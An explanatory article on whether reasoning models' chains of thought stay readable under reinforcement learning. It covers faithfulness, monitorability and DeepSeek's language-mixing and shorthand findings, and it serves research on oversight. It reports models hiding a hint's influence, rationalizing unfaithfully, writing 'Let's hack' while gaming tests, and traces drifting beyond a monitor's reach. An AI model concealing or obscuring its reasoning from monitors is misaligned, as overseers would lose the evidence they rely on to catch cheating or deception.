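# Evidence that reasoning traces stay legible under reinforcement learning

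## What it means for a reasoning trace to stay legible

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes intermediate text before answering. Researchers call this text the reasoning trace, or the chain of thought. Legibility is how well a reader, human or machine, can follow the trace.

Legibility matters mostly for oversight, because a trace sometimes reveals that a model is about to cheat or deceive. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) urged developers to protect this source of evidence while it lasts. One of their worries was that developers now improve reasoning models largely by rewarding correct final answers, regardless of how the trace is worded. A model could in principle drift into private shorthand or gibberish without losing reward. The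 evidence on how far this has happened, and under what kind of training, is patchy and partly disputed.

### Tokens, traces and the part that earns the reward

A language model handles text as tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software around it picks one, and the model runs again on the lengthened text. This loop produces both the trace and the answer. The developer's post *what is reasoning* explains that only a convention separates the two, with the model learning in training to put scratch work in one channel and its reply in another.

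Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, includes a sample problem about finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The reasoning uses Euclid's algorithm. Dividing 1071 by 462 leaves 147, dividing 462 by 147 leaves 21, and 21 divides 147 exactly, so the answer is 21.

Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards a model for a correct final result and does not score the reasoning text. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each final answer, and the training algorithm makes whatever the model wrote in its successful attempts more likely. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, analyse the simplest version, in which a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable reward, the usual name for this training when a program can check the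 answers.) Some invented attempts at the divisor problem would score like this:

| Trace | Final answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Euclid's algorithm in plain English | 21 | 1 |
| The same steps in Chinese | 21 | 1 |
| "147 lantern, lantern 21 soup" | 21 | 1 |
| "This one looks simple." | 21 | 1 |
| Euclid's algorithm in plain English, with a slip in the last line | 7 | 0 |

Let x be the prompt, z the trace, y the correct answer and π the model's probabilities. The expected reward is the average of π(y | x) over the training problems, where π(y | x) is the sum over all traces z of π(y | x, z) × π(z | x). The trace appears only inside that sum, so two models that reach the right answer equally often earn the same expected reward, whatever their traces look like.

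In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, the model imitates example texts, often reasoning traces, and the training algorithm scores every token it predicts. If the examples reason in English, the algorithm penalizes the model for the lantern trace even when it ends in 21.

### Legible, present, faithful, monitorable

Arguments about whether traces are "still readable" tend to run together four properties that can come apart.

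*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) introduces a legibility scale from 0 to 4. A trace scores 0 if it is gibberish or in a different language from the prompt, and 4 if the user can follow it easily from start to finish. The scale doesn't measure whether the reasoning is good, so a trace that goes down wrong paths is still legible if a person can follow it. To check the scale, the team at Google DeepMind encoded good traces in Base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits. The legibility scores fell sharply, although every reasoning step could still be recovered by decoding the text.

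Emmons and colleagues distinguish legibility from coverage, which is whether the reasoning is present in the trace at all. A trace has full coverage if a person with the user's expertise could get from it to the model's answer without supplying any non-trivial step. In one test, they deleted more and more of a model's worked solution to a chemistry problem until only a stated intention to solve the problem remained, which was perfectly legible but contained almost none of the reasoning. Loss of coverage is also the concern with GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model that does more of its reasoning out of human view, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts* (2026).

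Faithfulness is how far a trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. A readable trace can be very unfaithful. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and answered no. Asked the reverse question, it ignored the hemispheres, argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and answered no again. Each trace reads well, but no single stable rule yields both. The model answered no in 198 of 200 runs of the first question and 126 of 200 runs of the second.

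Across 4,834 such question pairs and 15 models, the share of pairs that met their test for unfaithfulness ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on to about 13% for GPT-4o-mini. Models that do not reason at length before answering had the highest rates, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had a rate of 0.37%. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that reversing a question might change which facts a model recalls, which could produce some of the pattern without any rationalizing.

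Results are worse in tests with planted hints. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced the answer of one of twelve open-weight reasoning models. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its trace but not in its answer. In 11.8%, it mentioned the hint in neither place, so even a careful reader of the trace would have missed the hint's influence. The cases were built to contain an embarrassing influence, so the 11.8% rate is weak evidence about ordinary use, but it does show that good legibility scores are not enough to establish faithfulness.

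Monitorability concerns what an observer can learn from the trace. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines it as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour, so it depends on the monitor as well as the model. OpenAI tests it in three ways. Researchers change something in the model's surroundings, such as adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can detect why the behaviour changed. They choose problems with only a few valid solution paths and check whether the monitor can identify which one the model took. Or they measure a property of the output, such as whether the code games its tests, and check whether the monitor could have predicted it.

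A trace full of odd words may still be monitorable if it contains the phrase "Let's hack", which Korbak and colleagues list among the things models have written while misbehaving. A well-written trace can still leave a monitor unable to tell what the model is doing. OpenAI found very low monitorability on one of its tests, which looks for reasoning about flattering the user. A related property, trace controllability, is how often a model follows instructions about the form or wording of its trace. A model that can reword its reasoning on request has at least part of the ability it would need to hide something from a monitor.

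### Why drift might happen, and why it might not

Language drift occurs when a model's traces move away from ordinary human language during training. One form is semantic drift, in which familiar words acquire new meanings. For example, a model might come to write "lantern" wherever it means "remainder". The argument for expecting drift is that outcome-based reinforcement learning does not tie traces to human text. Before reasoning models, as Korbak and colleagues point out, nearly all the pressure in training came from text that people had written or rated. Under outcome-based reinforcement learning, the trace becomes something like the model's internal activations, useful for reaching the answer and otherwise free to take any form.

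Sullivan and Koller turned this argument into theorems. They measure a model's drift from human language with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If P is the distribution of human language and Q is that of the model's output, the divergence is the sum of P(s) × ln(P(s)/Q(s)) over every text s. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. They prove that drift can grow without bound during a training run even if the reward never falls. Under supervised fine-tuning, however, drift has a finite limit because training moves the model toward example texts whose distance from human language is fixed.

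This result shows that some path leads arbitrarily far from English without reducing reward, but it leaves open whether a real training run would take that path. The ceiling for fine-tuning is similarly abstract, since it is finite but possibly high.

Sullivan and Koller's third theorem is that however much drift a developer allows, allowing more makes a higher maximum reward possible. The proof relies on the best-scoring model putting all its probability on a single answer, which counts as moving away from human language even if the traces stay exactly the same. Sullivan and Koller accept this, but they reply that if a trace that would lead a person to the wrong answer now leads the model to the right one, the meaning of the trace has changed. They also say they have not established how large the trade-off is, so on the mathematics alone, keeping traces readable might reduce accuracy greatly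 or by an amount too small to notice.

Drift can also come from pressure on the trace, which here means any training signal that rewards, penalizes or imitates particular reasoning text, by design or by accident. The simplest example is a length penalty, which lowers the reward as the number of tokens grows. Under such a penalty, the lantern trace earns more reward than Euclid written out in full sentences, and "This one looks simple" might earn more than both. Korbak and colleagues warned that a length penalty could make a model skip important steps. OpenAI lists limits on reasoning length among the ways that reinforcement learning could reduce monitorability, along with noise in the training updates, which could change the wording at random.

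Several things help keep a trace legible. Before reinforcement learning, the model is pretrained on an enormous body of human text, and Korbak and colleagues argue that this gives it a strong tendency to use its trace much as people use language. This starting point matters because the algorithm can reinforce only what the model writes. A private code would have to appear by chance, and lead to correct answers, before training could favour it.

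Many training set-ups also include a KL penalty, which holds the model near its starting point. The quantity to maximize becomes:

expected reward − β × KL(current model ‖ starting model)

The developer chooses β, which sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that at some point in a trace the starting model would write "lantern" with probability 0.001 and the current model would write it with probability 0.5, making it 500 times as likely. The natural logarithm of 500 is about 6.2, so with β at 0.01 the penalty for that word is about 0.06. Twenty such words subtract more than the single point that a correct answer earns. With β at 0.001, they subtract about an eighth of a point, which a small gain in accuracy could offset. The starting model matters too, because a penalty that keeps the current model close to an unreadable starting model preserves the unreadability.

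Developers can also fine-tune a model on readable traces, before reinforcement learning or between rounds of it. This sets a readable starting point, but it also puts pressure on the trace. The model may learn to produce text that looks like good reasoning without becoming any more faithful.

### The case for legibility, as three claims

Those who expect traces to remain readable rely on three claims, each of which could turn out to be false.

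The readability claim is that people can still read most traces from frontier models, the most capable ones of their time. Emmons and colleagues provide some of the best early evidence for it. They had a language model grade the traces of five reasoning models on hard benchmark questions. Average legibility ranged from 97.3% of the maximum for Qwen3 235B to 99.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and coverage was slightly lower, from 95.3% to 99.4%. They graded only traces from questions that the models answered correctly, and all five models date from 2025. Jose (2025) used his own model judge in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* and reported frequent illegible passages from DeepSeek-R1, which scored 99.2% for legibility in Emmons and colleagues' study. These results conflict if the conditions were the same, so at least one of the measurements needs a closer look.

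The necessity claim is that hard problems need serial reasoning, in which each step depends on the one before, and that long chains of such steps have to pass through written tokens. It is based on the design of the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all frontier models, which does only a fixed amount of layered computation before each token. Even if true, the claim guarantees only that the information is present in the trace. Korbak and colleagues note that a model could pass it along in tokens whose meaning nobody else can decode. How long the claim will hold depends partly on no-trace capability, which is what a model can solve without writing any reasoning. It also depends on the use of recurrent depth, an architecture that passes information through some layers more than once before each token and so fits more serial steps into each one.

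The small-run claim is that reasoning traces have drifted away from human language mainly in small or poorly regularized training runs. A run is regularized when something such as a KL penalty limits how far training can move the model. Serious drift in a single large, carefully regularized run would weaken the claim. Academics can also inspect traces in full only from small runs, so they would find drift there first even if it were just as common in the largest runs.

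### What outsiders can read

Full traces come mainly from open-weight models, whose published parameters let anyone run them and record every token. Examples include DeepSeek's models, Alibaba's Qwen models, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and OpenAI's gpt-oss. OpenAI released gpt-oss with readable raw traces, but its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says that the company's hosted models "will not offer this feature for the time being".

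As of autumn 2026, the three large American developers all withhold the raw text of their hosted models' reasoning traces but charge for the tokens in it.

| Developer | What a customer can get | What arrives by default | Where full traces exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A summary, on models that support one | No reasoning text | The open-weight gpt-oss models |
| Anthropic | A summary | Nothing on recent models; a summary on Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model |
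| Google | A summary | No reasoning text | None for Gemini |

In its *Reasoning models* guide, OpenAI tells developers that its interface does not return the reasoning text, even when the model carries its reasoning over from one request to the next. An earlier edition of the guide explains how to request a summary. Google has a comparable setting for "thought summaries". Anthropic has reduced access to the trace the most. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full trace and the Claude 4 models return summaries. The newest models don't return a summary unless a developer asks for one, and Anthropic warns that several of them may refuse to spell out their internal reasoning in the reply.

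Summaries of reasoning traces are weak evidence about whether the traces themselves are legible. At Anthropic, a separate model writes the summaries, so their fluency reflects that model and not the one doing the reasoning. The tidy run through Euclid's algorithm in Anthropic's guide is one of these summaries, and the raw trace could have been wordier, terser or stranger.

Excerpts of raw text from closed models reach the public through research papers, the reports that developers publish with new models, and evaluations by outside groups with special access. Somebody chose each excerpt, usually because it was striking. If one trace in a thousand contains a bizarre passage and a laboratory reads a hundred thousand traces, it will find about a hundred bizarre passages, and a reader who sees three of them can't tell from them how common such passages are. The bias can run the other way when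 a developer picks samples to show that its model reasons clearly.

Limited access to full traces also skews the evidence. In December 2025, OpenAI compared its own models with outside models whose full traces it could access: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking, and an eight-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The comparison included only one older model from Anthropic and none from Google. Emmons and colleagues could grade Gemini's raw traces because they work at Google DeepMind. Evidence on the strongest closed models therefore comes largely from the companies that sell them, or from people those companies give access to.

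### How researchers measure legibility

Four measures recur in the evidence, and each misses something:

- Model judges: a second language model grades each trace against a written scale, so the result depends on the grader and the scale (Emmons and colleagues' scale gives 0 to a flawless Chinese trace if the prompt was in English).
- Non-Latin character share: the fraction of a trace's characters from outside the Latin alphabet, which catches switches into Chinese or Russian and misses strange English.
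- Word frequency against web text: how much more often a word occurs in traces than on ordinary web pages, which picks out pet words but cannot tell what they mean.
- Guessing the answer from a partial trace: a reader, usually another model, sees the trace up to some point and predicts the final answer, though a strong reader may simply solve the problem itself.

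## DeepSeek-R1-Zero and R1: language mixing and the reward that reduced it

In January 2025 DeepSeek released two reasoning models built on the same pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. It trained the first, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, without any example traces to imitate, and found the output hard to read. It trained the second, DeepSeek-R1, partly to fix that. V3-Base has 671 billion parameters, so the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), is early evidence on whether drift happens only in small runs.

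### R1-Zero: rewards for the answer and the format

R1-Zero's reward had two parts. For the accuracy reward, a program compared the final answer with the known solution or ran the model's code against test cases. For the format reward, the model had to put its reasoning between a pair of markers. DeepSeek deliberately placed no constraints on the content of the reasoning. It also did not use a neural network to score answers, because it had found that models may learn to exploit such scorers in large training runs.

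The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same question. Each attempt earns a reward r, from which the algorithm computes an advantage:

advantage = (r − the group's mean reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of 16 attempts are right and a right answer gets a reward of 1, each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The advantage applies to the whole attempt, so training reinforces a Chinese word in the middle of a successful English derivation whether or not the word helped.

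GRPO includes a KL penalty, but DeepSeek used a loose version of it. Because training runs for thousands of steps, DeepSeek periodically replaced the penalty's reference model with the latest version of the model in training. This slows drift but doesn't limit how far the model can eventually move from where it started. In a 32-billion-parameter version of the R1-Zero experiment, DeepSeek replaced the reference model every 400 steps and set the penalty's weight, β, to 0.001.

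As R1-Zero trained on outcome rewards, its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and its responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common; "wait" hardly appeared early in training and spiked after step 8,000. The rewards clearly changed how the model wrote, but any reader can follow this particular change.

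The "poor readability, and language mixing" that DeepSeek reported in R1-Zero were fairly ordinary faults. Responses sometimes mixed languages or lacked the formatting that makes an answer easy to find. The summary after the trace gave only the final answer, with no explanation. R1-Zero also tended to write "we", or to avoid pronouns, where DeepSeek thought users would prefer "I". DeepSeek says it changed these things mainly to improve user experience. It doesn't claim that words had acquired private meanings, and it gives no rate for the mixing. A sample it published from an intermediate version of R1-Zero is in ordinary English and includes the phrase "Wait, wait. Wait."

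### How DeepSeek trained R1

For R1, DeepSeek returned to V3-Base and first used supervised fine-tuning on several thousand readable traces. To produce these, DeepSeek sampled several of R1-Zero's attempts at each problem and kept those with correct answers and a readable format, filtering out repetition and mixed languages. Human annotators rewrote some traces in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. To deal with language mixing, DeepSeek told the rewriting model to "Translate the thinking process to the same language as the question."

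The second stage was reinforcement learning on mathematics, code, science and logic problems. Despite the readable start, traces often mixed languages, particularly when the prompts came in several languages. DeepSeek therefore added a reward for staying in one language.

DeepSeek then used the resulting model to generate training data and started again from V3-Base. For each prompt, it sampled several traces and kept only the correct ones. It also threw out traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, because the output was still "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read". This left about 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and similar tasks, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole set.

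The last stage was more reinforcement learning, on reasoning problems with checkable answers and on general requests, where reward models scored the responses for human preferences. DeepSeek scored helpfulness only on the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning, but scored harmlessness on the whole response, including the reasoning trace.

Every stage of this pipeline put some pressure on the trace, so R1-Zero is a better test than R1 of whether outcome rewards alone leave traces readable. R1's readability is poor evidence that they do, as is the readability of the six smaller models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's 800,000 examples.

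The more readable model also did better on most benchmarks:

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 71.0% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 95.9% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 73.3% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0% | 65.9% |

R1 had more data and more training stages, so these scores can't isolate the effect of making traces readable. But the rest of the pipeline outweighed any penalty on three of the four tests.

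### The language-consistency reward and its cost

The reward is a simple proportion:

language-consistency reward = words in the target language / all words in the trace

DeepSeek added the language consistency reward directly to the accuracy reward. For an English question, a correct answer gets a total reward of 2 if the trace is all in English, 1.9 if one-tenth of it is in Chinese, and 1 if it is all in Chinese. A wrong answer after an all-English trace also gets 1.

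On easy problems, GRPO can turn a small difference in the language reward into a heavy penalty. Suppose all four attempts at a problem are correct, three of them entirely in English and one of them one-tenth Chinese. The accuracy rewards cancel out, leaving only the difference in language. Dividing by the small standard deviation gives the English attempts an advantage of about 0.6 and the mixed one about −1.7, the same as if the mixed attempt had got the answer wrong.

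The reward checks only which language each word belongs to, so the trace "147 lantern, lantern 21 soup" would earn the full reward for an English question. The shorthand that DeepSeek's later V3.2 model uses in long traces would also earn the full reward, as long as it is in the right language.

To measure how the reward affected performance, DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with and without it. This model has about a hundredth of R1's parameters. The share of words in the target language stayed stable with the reward and gradually fell without it, although even without it the plotted values seem to stay above about 85% over some 5,000 steps. With the reward, accuracy was comparable on the mathematics benchmark and slightly lower on the coding one.

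*DeepSeek-R1* plots the drop in coding accuracy without stating its size, and Sullivan and Koller's theorem that limiting drift limits reward can't be used to calculate it. The coding curves fit on an axis that runs from 38% to 50%, so the drop can't have been much more than 12 points, and the description of it as "slight" suggests much less. DeepSeek reports no such comparison for R1 itself, so the evidence that the reward for reducing language mixing lowered accuracy only slightly comes from a small model.

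At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, DeepSeek estimates that computing time cost $10,000 for creating the fine-tuning data and $82,000 for training R1, compared with $202,000 for training R1-Zero. These figures exclude V3-Base's pretraining and the annotators' work.

### How far R1-Zero drifted

R1-Zero's traces moved away from ordinary writing even though it was a large run, which counts against the claim that drift is confined to small runs. The claim also allows for drift in poorly regularized runs, and R1-Zero's loose KL penalty and moving reference model arguably make it one of those. I think that defense is fair, but it makes the claim less reassuring, because DeepSeek's recipe produced one of the strongest open models of its time and other developers could have good reasons to copy it.

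Outside measurements make the drift look milder. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, counted switches between Chinese and English on 500 mathematics problems, ignoring formulas and code. With English prompts, R1-Zero and R1 never switched. With Chinese prompts they did, as did QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba:

| Model | Problems with a switch | Switches per problem | Tokens outside the prompt's language |
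|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (pretraining only) | 14.8% | 1.98 | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (fine-tuning and human feedback) | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (outcome rewards) | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% |

R1-Zero mixed languages on fewer problems than R1, the opposite of what DeepSeek's account suggests. Li and colleagues suspect their sampling method caused this, because it always picks the most probable next token. DeepSeek avoided that method in its evaluations because it makes long outputs repetitive and the results erratic.

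The last column fits DeepSeek's account better. R1-Zero switched languages rarely but stayed in the other language for longer, so the share of its text outside the prompt's language was about twice R1's. The language-consistency reward penalizes that share. R1's short, frequent switches would lower its reward by only about 0.004, which may be why they remained after training.

### Whether mixing languages is drift at all

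Many of the language switches that Li and colleagues found in QwQ-32B-Preview resemble those bilingual people make in conversation. The model used the English word "undefined" in a Chinese sentence about dividing by zero, where one Chinese equivalent can also mean "meaningless" and another can suggest "not defined yet". The English word is also one token, while each Chinese equivalent is two. Elsewhere the model used English for technical terms such as "Pythagorean identity" or stock phrases such as "Final Answer". Sometimes it switched language completely when it was stuck, and it often still failed to solve the problem.

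Mixing languages counts as language drift by the definition used here, since people seldom write mathematics that way even if they talk that way. It isn't semantic drift, because each word keeps its ordinary meaning and a translator can put the trace into a single language, as DeepSeek did when preparing R1's first examples. A monitor that reads both languages should therefore miss very little, though someone who reads only English will miss a good deal.

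Language mixing is more worrying as evidence of how training changes traces. Li and colleagues examined successive versions of a small model, Tina-Open-RS1, and found that mixing increased during reinforcement learning. Among attempts at the same problem, those that mixed languages scored better, so GRPO reinforced them. People who expect drift have this process in mind, although the rewarded wording here came from two human languages the model already knew. Li and colleagues also make the broader claim that outcome rewards promote mixing, but they call it preliminary because the larger models they compared also differ in other stages of training.

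### Whether mixing improves accuracy

If mixing languages helps a model reason, keeping its traces in one language should reduce accuracy. Li and colleagues tested this by blocking English tokens while QwQ-32B-Preview answered Chinese prompts. Accuracy on the 500 mathematics problems fell by 5.6 percentage points, a statistically significant drop. But the same restriction improved accuracy on fill-in-the-blank mathematics questions from China's college entrance examination, even though the model tended to switch into English on those questions when it could.

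They then trained a small classifier to predict from the model's internal activations whether a language switch would help, and used it to block or force switches. This raised accuracy by 1.6 points on the first set of problems and 2.9 on the second, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 2.1 points across five random splits of the data. Apparently some switches help and others hurt, and the model's choices about when to switch can be improved.

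Other studies disagree about whether language mixing harms reasoning. Logic-RL (2025), which Li and colleagues discuss, studied a smaller model and concluded from a single set of logic puzzles that mixing harms reasoning. *x1* (2026), which studies a model that can choose which language to think in, found slightly larger gains on a set of multilingual mathematics problems where mixing increased (0.26%) than where it decreased (0.21%). The difference is tiny, and the result is only a correlation. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that models mix more on harder tasks, and most of all when the prompt is in neither English nor Chinese, so a raw comparison of mixed and unmixed traces partly compares hard problems with easy ones.

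The 5.6-point drop is the largest in these studies, and it probably overstates how much performance a developer would lose. QwQ-32B-Preview had learned to reason with both languages available, and Li and colleagues restricted it to one only at inference. They acknowledge that such a hard constraint may itself reduce performance. DeepSeek's seven-billion-parameter model had the language reward throughout its reinforcement learning, which gave it time to adapt, and its mathematics scores stayed roughly level.

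## DeepSeek V3.2: shorthand in long traces

DeepSeek V3.2 (December 2025) tends to begin a long trace in ordinary English and end it in clipped notes, with missing verbs, shortened names and the occasional Chinese word. DeepSeek trained it under a length penalty, so the notes could be the start of a private code for saving tokens. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (2025), by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, surveys explanations for odd-looking traces. 1a3orn later examined V3.2's traces closely and concluded that the model was imitating people's hurried notes.

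### A large run with a price on length

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) confirms the set-up. For reasoning and agent tasks, DeepSeek combined a reward for the outcome with a length penalty and a language-consistency reward, which it had already used for R1. It wanted a model that was cheaper and faster to run. It also trained an experimental variant, V3.2-Speciale, with a weaker length penalty. On all eight benchmarks where DeepSeek compared the two, V3.2 wrote less and scored lower. Four of them show the range:

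| Benchmark | V3.2: score and output tokens | Speciale: score and output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 93.1%, 16,000 | 96.0%, 23,000 |
| IMOAnswerBench (olympiad mathematics) | 78.3%, 27,000 | 84.5%, 45,000 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 83.3%, 16,000 | 88.7%, 27,000 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 82.4%, 7,000 | 85.7%, 16,000 |

Speciale's training also differed in using only reasoning data and extra material on mathematical proofs, so the penalty may not explain the whole gap. Comparing the two models could still help show whether the penalty causes the clipped style. If it does, Speciale's traces should stay closer to full sentences than V3.2's on the same problems.

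V3.2 is a useful test of the claim that drift happens mainly in small or poorly regularized runs, because its run was not small. The stages after pretraining cost more than 10% as much as pretraining itself and included thousands of steps of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek found that some domains, such as mathematics, did better with a weak KL penalty or none.

Other parts of the training recipe probably helped keep the wording stable. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models and used their output as example text for V3.2, so V3.2 learned some of its style by imitation. During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used top-p sampling, which picks each token from a shortlist of the most probable ones, and applied the same shortlist when updating the model. DeepSeek reports that this combination helped preserve language consistency. It should also make a private code less likely to develop,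 since the shortlist excludes the improbable tokens that a strange vocabulary would have to start from.

### From sentences to notes

1a3orn gave V3.2 automatically generated puzzles about the order of events, each named after an animal. The model might have to work out the full order from clues such as "Dog comes before Fish" and "Bird comes directly after Cat". A program can generate any number of these puzzles, so the model has almost certainly never seen a particular one before.

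Early in a trace, V3.2 writes nearly complete sentences, though it already drops some verbs. Much later it also drops spaces, and the sentences shrink to fragments. 1a3orn tracked this change over the course of the trace with two crude measures. The share of words that are forms of "to be" falls, whether token sampling is more random or less random. The share of punctuation marks with no space after them rises, as when "1, 2, 3, 4" becomes "1,2,3,4". Some of this may come from the puzzles, because once a solver understands the constraints, the remaining work is listing positions.

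The Chinese words make sense where they appear. In one trace, V3.2 wrote 至少, which means "at least", in the middle of English reasoning. Such words may persist despite the language-consistency reward because, like R1's short switches, they barely lower it.

There are two competing explanations for the shorthand. The first is that V3.2 is developing a compressed code because each token reduces its reward. If so, its new symbols should carry more meaning per token than the words they replace. The second is that V3.2 learned what people's rough notes look like during pretraining, and later training made it write that way more often. In that case, the shorthand should resemble human shorthand even where it saves no tokens, including the mistakes people make when they hurry.

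### Counting the tokens

In one trace V3.2 drew up a list of short names for the animals. 1a3orn ran the names through a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens:

| Full name | Tokens | Short name | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | Dg | 2 |
| Fish | 1 | Fs | 2 |
| Cat | 1 | Ct | 1 |
| Bird | 1 | Bd | 1 |

The four full names take four tokens and the short ones take six. Common words usually have a token of their own, while an unusual pair of letters may need two, so an abbreviation can be two keystrokes shorter and still take an extra token. A longer passage of V3.2's shorthand took 92 tokens, and 89 after 1a3orn restored the missing letters and changed nothing else. The shorthand was about 3% longer, even without counting the tokens V3.2 had used to draw up the list.

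This is good evidence that the abbreviations are not a code designed to save tokens. It is weaker evidence about the clipped grammar, because 1a3orn didn't put back the missing verbs. Leaving out "is" saves a token, and a length penalty would reward that. Reinforcement learning can also preserve a habit that wastes only a few tokens in a long trace.

V3.2 also wastes tokens on a much larger scale. DeepSeek found that it often checks its work redundantly, sometimes until it exceeds its limit of 128,000 tokens. Cutting those checks would save far more tokens than any abbreviation, so a shortage of tokens probably didn't force V3.2 to invent a code. 1a3orn adds that a good Orwell essay is far denser than the average trace, so traces could become much denser and still be in English.

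### The mistyped Chinese phrase

1a3orn's other main piece of evidence is a spelling mistake that another user had pointed out. A model had written 也不知到 in a trace. The phrase makes no sense, but 也不知道 means "also don't know". The final characters, 到 and 道, are both pronounced *dào*. People usually type Chinese by spelling the sound on a Latin keyboard and choosing from the characters that match, so it is easy to pick the wrong one.

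The obvious explanation for this error is that the model learned it from text that people had typed quickly. The model doesn't use a keyboard, so the error can't come from its own typing. The wrong character is also no shorter than the right one, so using it wouldn't help compress the trace. 1a3orn found only a few such errors, but each is hard to explain any other way.

The error is evidence about where the words came from, but a model can still give a borrowed word a new meaning. Nothing in 1a3orn's examples suggests that V3.2 does this, and 至少 has its usual meaning of "at least" in them.

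### How far the objections succeed

Several people who discussed the essay doubted that its conclusion was reassuring. Private notes can be unreadable to everyone except their author without being in a new language. One critic thought this was the most likely way for traces to stop being useful as evidence of misbehaviour, even with no intent to hide anything. The objection is right. V3.2's short names are easy to decode because the trace lists what they stand for, but a trace full of unexplained abbreviations could be just as human in origin and still be impossible for any monitor to understand.

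The objection about drift is partly right. Human languages, critics pointed out, usually change gradually rather than give way to a newly invented rival. The need to be understood by other people slows this change, but outcome-based reinforcement learning doesn't require traces to be understood. The token count can't rule out gradual change, because a drifting vocabulary needn't be more efficient than English, and 1a3orn conceded that the essay had not argued against this kind of drift. However, the objection includes no evidence that V3.2 has drifted. Finding semantic drift would require comparing how the model uses the same words at different stages of training.

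One critic did offer evidence: DeepSeek had needed fine-tuning between rounds of reinforcement learning to keep R1's traces comprehensible. 1a3orn replied that the language-consistency reward would penalize a real person's bilingual notes just as much as an invented code. The reply is sound, because DeepSeek's countermeasures show that the traces had moved away from tidy single-language prose, which could have happened whether R1 was mixing languages or inventing a code.

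1a3orn also asked whether anyone had ever invented a language to solve a problem that wasn't about language. Lojban, a language designed to be less ambiguous than natural ones, has not featured in important scientific discoveries, and calculus added some notation to languages people already used. Critics cited mathematical, logical and programming languages as counterexamples. These weaken the historical argument, but they are a poor model for gibberish because people design them for others to learn.

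The complaint about the sample is also fair. Ordering puzzles involve a few names, a fixed set of rules and a lot of listing, all of which encourage abbreviation. 1a3orn acknowledged that the puzzles are narrow, but had also looked at hundreds of traces from various open-weight models, including Ling and GLM, and found the same kind of human shorthand. Unlike the puzzle results, this finding is an impression from reading and is not backed by counts. It also doesn't cover OpenAI's early reasoning models, whose much stranger wording 1a3orn treats as a separate problem.

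The programmer Simon Willison gave V3.2 a more open-ended task when he asked it for an image of a pelican riding a bicycle. Its trace set out the wheel radius, seat height and handlebar position in plain phrases. But the trace was only a few lines long, and V3.2's puzzle traces are also readable in their first few lines. Long traces from open-ended work would be a better test.

### Length pressure in other open-weight models

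A model can shorten its trace by writing more densely or by reasoning less, and only denser writing would suggest that a code was forming. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) warn that a shorter trace "may only show that the model stopped sooner", so they compare paired runs of the same question after matching the amount of reasoning. They use Qwen3-14B with a prompt that announces a token limit, and OpenAI's gpt-oss models at different effort settings.

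A harsh penalty on a very small model seems to have produced less reasoning. In *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026), Llama-3.2-1B earned 1 for a correct answer and lost 0.005 for every token it wrote. After 50 steps of training, its average response to a set of school mathematics problems had fallen from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and its accuracy from 53.9% to 35.6%. Those figures imply that its average reward rose:

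before: 0.539 − (0.005 × 78.4) = 0.147

after: 0.356 − (0.005 × 29.4) = 0.209

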